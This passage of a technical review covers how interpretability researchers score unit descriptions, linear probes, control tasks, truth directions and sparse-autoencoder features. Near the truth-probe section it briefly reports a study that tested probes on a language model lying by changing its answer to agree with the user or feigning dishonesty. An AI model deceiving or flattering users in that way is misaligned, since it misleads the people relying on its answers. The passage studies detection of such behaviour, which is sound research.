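Oikarinen and colleagues asked which scores could have caught such errors. They found that almost every published method compares two lists of numbers. One list contains the unit's activation on each input, and the other records how well each input fits the description. The methods differ in the formula that compares the lists, the source of the second list (human raters, existing labels or another model), the size of an input (a pixel, a token or a whole image) and the dataset. The researchers could therefore describe 19 studies that look very different by the same few choices, and test the formulas separately.

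They started with units whose correct concept they knew or could reasonably assume, then damaged the concept's labels. In the missing-labels test, they deleted each positive label with a probability of one half, which makes the concept too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they added positive labels to random inputs until there were about twice as many, which makes the concept too broad. A sensible score should fall in both cases. They required the score to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90 per cent of units, both in real networks and in simulations of units that matched their concept perfectly. The table gives the results for real networks, using "coverage" and "purity" in place of the paper's own terms.

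| Score | Units whose score fell, missing labels | Units whose score fell, extra labels | Passes overall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 99% | 0% | no |
| Coverage | 46% | 100% | no |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | no |
| AUC, as INVERT uses it | 53% | 100% | no |
| IoU or F1 | 94% | 100% | yes |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% | yes |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | no |

Two other scores passed: the cosine of the angle between the lists, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines coverage and purity over many thresholds. The failures mostly involve rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in one image in a thousand and a unit matches it perfectly. Deleting half of the concept's labels moves those images into the negative group, where they make up about one image in two thousand, so the AUC drops only from 1 to 0.99975.

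Purity fails the extra-labels test because it ignores the inputs on which a unit is inactive. In the six-animal example, the unit is inactive on the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which is evidence against "animal", but these three never appear among the images that activate it most. A rater who looks only at the most activating images is measuring purity alone, so "pet" and "animal" seem equally good.

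Random inputs help only if they include an animal that is not a pet. Oikarinen and colleagues mixed 25 top inputs with 25 random ones. If one image in a thousand shows such an animal, the chance that the random half contains one is about 2.5 per cent. This is the same calculation as for "2001", and Oikarinen and colleagues use it to explain why descriptions with very high scores did so badly in the test of Huang and colleagues. The problem was the choice of inputs, not the formula for correlation. For units with a known concept, they also measured how well each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Correlation reached 0.88 over all inputs but only 0.66 over top and random inputs, slightly below purity.

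Practice has changed unevenly since then. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) computes the correlation over a full test set of 10,000 inputs, while *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) still checks each description on 10 top examples and 15 random ones.

### Scores that change with the sample

Automated descriptions have become much cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Nobody can read 1.5 million descriptions, so researchers rely on scores to decide which units to study.

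van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether the scores are stable enough for this. They scored features of sparse autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and repeated the procedure with different random draws of activating examples. Their measure of reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

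reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature).

For the simulation score, the estimates were −0.02 and −0.05, effectively zero. The ten best features in one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best in another. The estimates were 0.18 and 0.07 for an easier task, in which a model only has to say whether a passage activates the feature. Average scores stayed fairly steady, so a paper that reports only averages would not reveal the problem.

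A value near zero could also arise if all the features had equally good descriptions, leaving no real differences to detect. In either case, a ranking from a single draw is useless. If GPT-2's neurons behave the same way, a cut-off at 0.8 selects some neurons because their ten excerpts happened to give high scores, which would also help explain the poor results of Huang and colleagues.

### Writing new inputs to test a description

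Existing text and photographs may contain few examples that could expose a wrong description, so researchers also generate new ones. Atkinson and Feucht describe an early method of this kind, SASC, from 2023. A language model writes texts that fit the description, and the description's score is the unit's average activation on these texts minus its average activation on unrelated texts. In a test on artificial units with known descriptions, SASC recovered 88 per cent of the descriptions.

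Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, apply the idea to image networks. They derive candidate descriptions from a unit's strongest images, pass each candidate to an image generator and count how many of the new pictures activate the unit more strongly than 99 per cent of the original dataset does. For one unit, "curly dense coat" did so in 98 per cent of the new pictures and "small round beards" in only 26 per cent, although both candidates came from the unit's strongest images. For ResNet-50, the average rate was 86 per cent after Ji and colleagues discarded candidates with below-average rates. Without that step it was 73 per cent, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 58 per cent for an earlier method, CLIP-Dissect.

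This rate measures coverage on generated pictures. It can show that "animal" is too broad a description of the pet unit, because the generator will draw bears and flamingos, but it cannot show that "dog" is too narrow. The unit's strongest examples can show that "dog" is too narrow but not that "animal" is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend combining generated inputs with a measure of purity on existing data, as Huang and colleagues had done.

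Generated counterexamples can also test purity, provided they are difficult enough. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) instructs a model to write negative sentences on a completely unrelated topic. Such sentences would probably have missed an error that Huang and colleagues found in one neuron's description, "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". They wrote pairs of sentences that differed in a single word, such as one about a pandemic with a "negligible" effect on the economy and one with a "drastic" effect. The neuron was about as active on the large changes as on the small ones. The right counterexamples depend on the description. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, notes that a unit for a grammatical pattern should stay active when the words change, while a unit for a particular word need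 not.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, automate the whole cycle. For each candidate description, their system writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched prompts that should not. It then revises the description based on the failures, up to four times. One feature was first described as "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The revised descriptions all identified informal French, which the first had not mentioned.

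The overall results are less persuasive than this example. A revised description ranked first for 64 per cent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet, though Claude was tested on only 60 features. But each original description was ranked against up to four revisions. If all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80 per cent of the time by chance. The system also writes a separate set of prompts for each description, so one can rank higher because its prompts are easier.

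A preliminary result in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) suggests that automated descriptions can lose or distort information contained in examples of what activates a feature. The paper tests a feature by giving a language model 15 passages that activate it, having the model write ten similar ones, and counting how many of these also activate the feature. Adding an automated description to the model's instructions made the new passages less likely to activate the feature.

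### Descriptions without a definite set

All of these tests assume that a description picks out a set. Huang and colleagues decide in a footnote whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003. Other descriptions from Bills and colleagues are harder to interpret. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may denote all such punctuation or only periods. Suppose a neuron is active only on periods, and the test strings contain equal numbers of periods, question marks and exclamation marks. Coverage, purity and F1 are all 1 if the description denotes only periods, but coverage is 1/3 and F1 is 0.5 if it denotes all sentence-ending punctuation.

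More than 30 per cent of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", which can be read in several ways. For example, "mentions of pizza and related food items" might include Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. Because GPT-3.5 decided which strings belonged to each set, the results of Huang and colleagues depend partly on how it interpreted such phrases. They removed ambiguous sentences, which made the test fairer but left borderline cases of each concept untested. Tests that use generated inputs also miss these cases when the instructions call for clear examples. *SAEExplainer* (2026), for instance, requires every test sentence to match the description unambiguously.

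Paraphrasing a description can also change its score, depending on the scoring method. Van der Ben and colleagues examined one method in which a model reads a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks fit the description. When they paraphrased the descriptions, the reliability of this score was only 0.24 for one model and 0.27 for the other, compared with 0.86 and 0.93 for the simulation score.

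Context causes a different difficulty, as it did for "bank" in the first section. The neuron for weekdays after "on" responds to the string "Thursday" in some contexts but not others, so no list of words can describe it correctly. The description "a day or an internet platform after the word 'on'" would be closer.

Huang and colleagues suggest writing the descriptions in a formal language, such as a programming language, instead of ordinary language. A short program can specify exactly which words begin with "an". But nobody can write a short program for "words expressing appreciation", and if a trained classifier were used instead, someone would again have to decide where its boundary should lie. Mu and Andreas's formulas are precise only because people had already labelled the images.

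The framework of Oikarinen and colleagues allows a more modest improvement, because the list for a description can contain fractions. If three raters in ten think an input falls under the concept, its value is 0.3, which can go directly into the correlation. This works for borderline cases on which people disagree, but not for a phrase with two separate meanings. Averaging the two readings of the punctuation description would give every question mark a value of 0.5, which is wrong under either reading. A researcher has to write out each reading of such a phrase and test it separately.

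## Finding concepts in many units at once with trained classifiers

To find a concept in many units at once, a researcher labels inputs as instances or non-instances of the concept, then trains a second model, called a probe, to predict the labels from the units' activations. The labels specify in advance which of these inputs the concept covers, whereas a verbal description of a unit leaves someone to decide that afterward. If the probe predicts the labels of new inputs accurately, the activations contain enough information to pick out the concept, even if that information is spread across many units. But because the probe is also trained, a high score may be due more to the probe or the choice of inputs than to the network under study.

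### Allen's definition of denotation

Allen (2021), in *Neural Networks and Denotation*, uses this method to define denotation. He identifies a property with its extension, the set of inputs that have it. A group of units denotes a property with threshold t if a second model, trained only on the group's activations, can predict with performance above t which inputs have the property. One group can denote several properties, each with its own threshold.

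Allen separates three cases by the kind of second model used. In simple denotation, the second model only checks whether every unit in the group is active, the rule Zhang and colleagues used for groups of units. In linear denotation, the model adds up the activations with fixed weights and compares the total with a cut-off, so the boundary in activation space is flat. If only a more complex model gets above the threshold, Allen concludes that the activations capture the property but no group of units denotes it linearly.

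The definition doesn't specify how high t should be. A threshold is informative only if it is higher than the score a model could get without using the activations, and Allen's own experiment shows how much this matters.

Allen trained a network on 633,586 chess positions to predict which piece an expert would move next. The network had three hidden layers of 128 units and predicted the piece correctly in 37 per cent of test positions. He then trained several kinds of probe to predict three properties of a position from the network's activations. In the table below, the two columns for constant answers are calculated from the shares he reports.

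| Property | Share of positions | Accuracy, linear probe | Accuracy, always giving the commoner answer | F1, linear probe | F1, always answering yes | F1, convolutional probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White is ahead in material | 76% | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| White is in check | 4.7% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| White has too little material to win | 0.06% | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.0014 | 0.0012 | 0.13 |

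The linear probe's F1 of 0.86 for material advantage does not establish linear denotation, because a probe that always answers yes scores the same. Such a probe has a coverage of 1 and a purity equal to the property's share of positions, here 0.76, so its F1 is 2 × 0.76 / 1.76 = 0.86. Allen also noticed that the linear probe gave two neurons much larger weights than the rest. A probe using either neuron alone still reached 0.86, and he concluded that single neurons denote material advantage. This result does not establish denotation by a single neuron either, since the probe that always answers yes reaches 0.86 without using any neurons.

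High overlap is also easy to get here because most neurons in the network were active on more than 70 per cent of positions. A neuron active on a random 72 per cent of positions would have an F1 of about 0.74 for material advantage.

Two of the more complex probes reached an accuracy of 0.81, which is some evidence that the activations contain the property. This is a poor result, though, because material advantage is easy to read from the board. The network's input has a separate grid for each type of piece, with 1 for a white piece and −1 for a black one. White's lead is therefore a weighted sum of the inputs, with a weight of 9 for each entry in the queen grid, 5 for rooks and so on. A linear probe on the raw input could identify the property perfectly, so by Allen's definition the input denotes material advantage better than the trained network does.

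Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the best score possible from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the whole input. What matters is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If we apply this to Allen's accuracies, with a floor of 0.76 and a ceiling of 1, the linear probe recovers about 4 per cent of the gap and the convolutional probe about 20 per cent. In Garg's main test, small transformers had to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. When the data changed, the probe's score for a quantity needed in this calculation fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share recovered rose from 78 to 82 per cent. Without the ceiling, the lower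 score could be mistaken for a sign that the representation was damaged. Garg also re-examined four well-known claims about what language models represent. Some held up against a floor computed from the text alone, while the text largely explained others.

### The shape of the set

The choice of probe limits which sets it can find. Concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, use a flat boundary. A researcher collects examples of a concept, such as pictures with stripes, and counterexamples without it. If h is the list of activations for a picture, a linear classifier looks for a list of weights w and a bias b such that

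w · h + b > 0 for the examples, w · h + b < 0 for the counterexamples.

The vector w, called the concept activation vector, is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the side with the examples. The concept's region is everything on that side, including parts of the space where no picture falls. The boundary depends partly on the counterexamples, so a different random selection of them can produce a different vector. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes a variant by Nejadgholi and colleagues that avoids this by averaging the activations of the positive examples alone.

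A flat boundary may not exist even for a concept the network handles well. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) consider a network that classifies tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose its activations put the four animals at the corners of a square, with tigers opposite zebras. A straight line can cut off any one corner, so each class is linearly separable from the others. But the striped animals lie at the ends of one diagonal and the plain ones at the ends of the other. Because the diagonals cross, the convex-hull condition that Zhang and colleagues proved implies that no line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones. Training doesn't push the network to avoid this arrangement, since the labels don't include stripes.

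Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the half-space with a concept activation region, which can be curved and can consist of several separate pieces. Their starting point is a measure κ of how close two points are. The concept's density at a point h is

ρ(h) = average of κ(h, example) − average of κ(h, counterexample).

The region could be all the points where ρ is positive. In practice, they use a support vector classifier, which draws a similar boundary from a subset of the examples. For the four animals, it could draw one patch around the tigers and another around the zebras. If κ depends only on distance, rotating the activation space doesn't change the result. This removes the dependence on axes that Bau and colleagues found when they rotated a layer's channels.

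Crabbé and van der Schaar report that their regions locate concepts substantially more accurately than flat boundaries do. We should expect some improvement from a more flexible method. With a narrow enough κ, a classifier of this kind can draw a small region around every positive example and so fit any labelling of any finite set of distinct points. We can therefore tell whether the region has anything to do with the concept only by testing it on new examples.

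A pilot study with handwritten digits illustrates the difficulty. In *In Search of Meaning*, Bíla and Farkaš trained such regions on every layer of a small image network, for four visual concepts chosen by people and for clusters that an algorithm found in the activations. The classifiers were more accurate for the clusters than for the human concepts. Bíla and Farkaš acknowledge that this is partly because a cluster by definition consists of points that lie close together, while the instances of a human concept may be scattered. For both, accuracy was higher in layers closer to the output.

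A third method keeps the outlines and image positions of Network Dissection but drops the restriction to one channel. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, learned one weight for each channel and compared the weighted sum of the activation maps with the outlined concept. The boundary of the resulting set is flat in the space of channels. Lee, Lanza and Wermter report that the combinations represented concepts better than single channels did. A restricted version uses a few channels per concept. *Net2Vec* recommends 16 for objects, according to *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023). A typical late layer has hundreds of channels. *CE-FAM* (2025) also represents each concept as a weighted combination of activation maps.

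With mapping networks, a separate classifier for each concept takes the main network's activations as input, and a reasoning program then applies the axioms of an ontology to the results. In an example from Lee, Lanza and Wermter, one axiom is that a long train that is also a freight train is a long freight train. If the classifiers for "long train" and "freight train" both give positive results, the program infers the third concept. Since each classifier is itself a network, its boundary can in principle have any shape, and the axioms can combine the resulting sets by intersection and union. But the program may then identify a concept that the main network doesn't represent at all.

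This seems to happen in *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*, a later paper by de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2025) that uses the same artificial pictures of trains. They define each concept by a set of pictures that show it and a set that do not, and call this an extensional definition. Their network had learned to recognise "type A" trains, which the ontology defines as war trains or empty trains. For each concept, they looked for the 20 neurons that best separated the two sets.

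| Concept | Needed to recognise type A? | Average accuracy of the 20 best neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Empty train | yes | 0.99 |
| Has a reinforced car | yes | 0.99 |
| Has a passenger car | yes | 0.98 |
| War train | yes | 0.97 |
| Mixed train | no | 0.84 |
| Long freight train | no | 0.67 |
| Has an open-roof car | no | 0.61 |
| Has a long wagon | no | 0.60 |

The network has about two million neurons, so some will score well by chance. If every neuron's output were random on 400 pictures, the best 20 of two million would average about 0.61 accuracy. The last two concepts are at this chance level, while the first four are far above it. The 0.84 for mixed trains probably reflects an overlap with a concept that the network does need, because the ontology counts a train as mixed if it has a passenger car, a freight wagon and an empty wagon. For the first four concepts, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite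 did not need to combine units. However, the pictures are simple and computer-generated, and each test used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which makes high purity easier to achieve.

### What the probe learns by itself

More flexible probes make it harder to tell whether the score measures what the network has learned or what the probe has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a network's activations preserve all the information in the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from them, including recognising a concept that the network itself has not learned to recognise.

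Their remedy is to give the same probe a second task that the network can't have learned. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that predicted each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. The extension of a control tag is thus an arbitrary set of words, which a probe can find only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

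| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes are about equally accurate on the real task. The large non-linear probe did almost as well with arbitrary sets of words, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Measuring selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's advantage in accuracy may come from making individual words easier to recognise.

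Control tasks have had critics from early on. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they don't resemble language. The word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but it has only one control tag, so the ideal model for the control task simply memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one probe scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on parts of speech. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, though the paper's other tests had ranked it as the best. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels, since activations that make words easy to tell apart will help any probe memorise their labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative measure, the length of the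 shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. Labels that a probe has to memorise need a longer message than labels that follow a simple rule.

Researchers now adapt control tasks to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying an internal state from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. Copying succeeds more often for states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

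A control task rules out only the shortcut it was designed to test for. A highly selective probe can still track a different concept that overlaps with the intended one. It can also succeed by using information that the network itself never uses.

### Concepts as directions

Linear probes are popular partly because of the linear representation hypothesis. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) state one version of it in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. It holds that every concept has its own vector, and that the network represents an input by adding up the vectors of the concepts present. If "dogs" has the vector (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" has (0.6, 1.8), the representation of "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5).

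If the vectors are at right angles, each concept corresponds to a half-space, because its presence always moves the activations the same distance in the same direction. This holds less cleanly in superposition, where the vectors' directions overlap. Even with vectors at right angles, some sets have no flat boundary. A flat boundary can separate out inputs that mention dogs or cats, but not inputs that mention only one of the two, which have the same crossed arrangement as the striped animals. The hypothesis therefore doesn't imply that a linear probe can find every concept. A successful linear probe doesn't prove the hypothesis either, since a flat boundary can also divide many arrangements of points that are not sums of concept vectors.

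Word order is a more serious problem. Addition gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" exactly the same representation, and no probe of any shape can separate two inputs at the same point. One way out is to give "cats as subject" and "cats as object" separate vectors. McCoy and colleagues consider this unlikely in language models because it would take a huge number of vectors. They propose instead that networks combine a vector f for each word with a vector r for its role:

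representation = W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b,

where ⊗ multiplies every number in f by every number in r, and W and b reshape the result. They fitted this formula to the internal representations of seven language models and found a close match. It also worked for combinations that were missing from the fitting data, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence. This supports a systematic code for roles over a separate vector for every pair.

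If the role vectors in the formula are linearly independent, a linear calculation can recover the vector of the word that fills each role. But a linear probe, which draws a single flat boundary, may still fail to separate one word from the others. McCoy and colleagues illustrate their formula with pairs of letters in which A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3, so that "CA" becomes (3, 1). The pairs that begin with B lie between those that begin with A and those that begin with C, so it takes two flat boundaries to isolate them.

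Some features seem to need more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues (2025) described language models that represent the days of the week in a circle. If the days are evenly spaced, a straight line can separate any single day, or neighbours such as Saturday and Sunday, from the rest, but it cannot separate the pair Monday and Thursday. A single direction that points towards one day also cannot tell all seven apart. Tuesday and Thursday, for example, have the same value along the direction of Wednesday. Identifying the day takes two numbers, although checking whether it is Wednesday takes only one.

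### True statements and negation

The concept "true statement" is a demanding test for probes because its extension has no characteristic vocabulary. Changing one word can change whether a sentence is true. Researchers can still label simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" with little dispute.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers on a language model's activations to separate true statements from false ones, and Marks and Tegmark (2024) found directions that carried over to new topics and sentence structures. But Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated statements. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Marks and Tegmark suspected that such classifiers had picked up features that only correlate with truth in the training data.

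Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained the failure with two directions. In their model, the activations for a statement are

a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where μ is an average, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G depends only on truth. The effect of t_P reverses when somebody adds "not". Suppose that t_G is (1, 0), t_P is (0, 2) and μ is zero. A probe trained only on affirmative statements will point along their sum, (1, 2):

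| Statement | True? | Activations | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Australia | no | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Australia | yes | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | no | (−1, 2) | 3 |

The probe classifies the first two statements correctly and the other two incorrectly. The number τp is 1 whenever the statement names a city together with its own country, whether or not it contains "not". On affirmative statements, "true" and "names a matching city and country" have the same extension. When two labels agree on every training example, the training data cannot determine which of them the probe measures (Jayabahu 2026, *The Truth Was Never Gone*). A flat boundary for truth does exist in this example, at zero on the first coordinate, but finding it requires training the probe on negated statements too.

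The formula also predicts that the gap between the probe's scores for true and false negated statements is proportional to |t_G|² − |t_P|². The probe should therefore score the false statements higher if t_P is longer, fail to separate them from the true ones if the lengths are equal, and work if t_G is longer.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this pattern across the 32 layers of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on new ones from layer 4 onward. Between layers 4 and 10, they had an AUC of about 0 on negated statements, so they ranked almost every false statement above every true one. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted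 for about 33 per cent. In later layers t_G dominated, and the probes worked on negated statements too. The need for two directions may therefore reflect a stage in the model's processing more than a general fact about how it represents truth.

### True statements on new topics and tasks

Probes also fail on other kinds of statement, and a second direction doesn't fix these failures. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts transferred well to negations and to pairs of facts joined by "and", but poorly to counting statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. A flat boundary for the longer lists therefore existed, but in a different place from the one learned on lists of two. In arithmetic,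 probes trained on sums with one operation did worse on sums with two and worse still on sums with three.

The best directions also depend on the surrounding text. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the best directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the question. The members of the set therefore have to be statements in context, as with the word "bank". These results come from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and from the last token of each input, so larger models or other positions may behave differently.

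Studies disagree on whether these failures mean that a model has many notions of truth. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes generally failed on new tasks and that different tasks used perpendicular parts of activation space. Poulis and colleagues report that probes in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) worked better on simple logical changes to a statement than on questions from general-knowledge tests.

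Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and specialised directions exist side by side. They used statements that were true by definition, as empirical fact, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as a matter of ethics. In a 70-billion-parameter language model, a probe trained on any one of these types worked well on the other four. But the same probes had an AUC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying, one where the model changed its answer to agree with the user and one where the user had asked it to pretend to be dishonest.

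A probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that probes trained on one kind of statement fail to find it. Failed transfer therefore does not by itself show that no common direction exists. However, every kind of statement in the test also appeared in the training data, so the result shows that one flat boundary can fit all of these datasets, but not that it would hold for another kind of statement.

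The second kind of lying also tests a different concept. Ying and colleagues count true statements as lies in this dataset because the user expects false ones. A probe that tracked truth perfectly would therefore have an AUC of 0, so a low score does not count against a truth probe. A score near 0.5, however, suggests that the probe did not track truth here either.

How well a probe works may also depend on which facts the model can produce. In small language models, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared a trained linear probe with a single direction computed from matched pairs of true and false statements. The trained probe's advantage grew with the share of facts the model could not produce.

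A direction that ranks statements very well may still match the extension of "true" less closely than its AUC suggests. *Social Priors* (2026) used the approach of Bürger and colleagues to fit a general truth direction in Qwen3-32B. Its AUC was 1.0 on affirmative statements and on negated ones. The paper then applied the same direction to 200 new statements in 15 models, some of them fine-tuned versions, and the median AUC was 0.96. But with a cut-off that let through 1 per cent of the false statements, the direction picked out only half of the true ones. With a cut-off that let through 5 per cent, it picked out 76 per cent. If true and false statements are equally common, the IoU is about 0.50 at the first cut-off and 0.72 at the second.

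## Features learned by sparse autoencoders

Unlike a probe, which can find only concepts that somebody has already labelled, a sparse autoencoder learns many features from a network's activations without labels. Researchers then work out which concept, if any, each feature matches. Many hoped that these features would match concepts one to one, even though neurons do not.

### Encoder, activation rule and decoder

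To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers run a network on a large body of text and record one layer's activations for each token. Call these x, a list of n numbers. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the encoder gives each of d features a score,

z = W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc,

where d is much larger than n. An activation rule sets most of the scores to zero, which leaves a list of activations, a. The ReLU rule keeps every positive score, and the Top-K rule keeps only the K highest. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from a:

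x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is a feature's direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by the feature's activation and adds up the results. A feature's encoder weights therefore determine its activation set, and its decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction.

With ReLU, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁,

where the first term is the reconstruction error and ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the activations. If λ is zero, nothing stops the autoencoder from using a great many features for every token. A higher λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. Top-K autoencoders minimise only the first term, because K already limits the number of active features. To give an idea of the scale, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 73,728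 features on a layer of Gemma-2-2B, 32 times the number of dimensions in the layer. On average, between 80 and 320 features were active per token.

The superposition hypothesis is the main reason to expect one feature per concept. If x is the sum of a few directions from a list longer than n, an autoencoder that has to rebuild x from a few directions might do best by learning the directions the network uses. Concepts that share neurons would then each get a separate unit in the autoencoder.

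### Early results

Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer and extracted many features that people could interpret. According to the company, a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) pursued the same idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. This early work found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, among others. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and a team at OpenAI applied it to GPT-4.

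Most of this evidence concerned purity (whether a feature activates only on instances of the concept), not coverage (whether it activates on all of them). Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *A is for Absorption* that most studies looked at the inputs that activated a feature most strongly. The more rigorous studies, including those by Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues, measured purity but not coverage.

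### Purity and coverage of learned features

Chanin and colleagues measured both, using the first letter of a token as the concept because the correct label is never in doubt. They trained a linear probe on Gemma-2-2B for each of the 26 letters. For each letter, they then took the feature whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe's and tested it on tokens not used to train the probe. The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, a collection released by Google DeepMind.

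The letter features tended to have high purity and low coverage when few features were active per token, and the reverse when many were active. F1 was highest with about 25 to 50 active features in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second half, though the results varied by letter. No autoencoder matched the probes at any setting. The first-letter test by Zhang and colleagues could hardly reveal failures of coverage, because it included only features that already had high coverage.

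Most concepts have no such clear labels. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* therefore defines the concept by the passages that activate a feature. A language model writes new passages similar to these, and the feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that also activate it. The paper applied this test to an autoencoder with about a million features. Of the features tested, 1,347 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Among these, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth.

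Poor writing does not seem to explain why some passages failed to activate a feature. Human raters compared 62 of these passages with real examples of text that activated the feature, and judged 79 per cent of them indistinguishable from the examples. They judged 83 per cent indistinguishable among passages that did activate the feature.

Average sensitivity was fairly high but declined as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. These averages are probably too high, because the test excluded rare features and those that often became inactive when the passage was shortened, which removed 79 per cent of the features in the largest dictionaries. The test can also miss systematic gaps. If a feature for "starts with S" is active on every such word except "short", few of the new passages will use "short", so the feature's sensitivity will still be close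 to 1.

### Splitting

A larger dictionary often splits one broad feature into several narrower ones. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a small dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, while a larger one had three. Zhang and colleagues define a feature as split when the set of inputs that activate it is approximately the union of the sets that activate the narrower features, and those narrower sets barely overlap. They expect little overlap because inputs in the overlap would activate several features at once, which would reduce sparsity.

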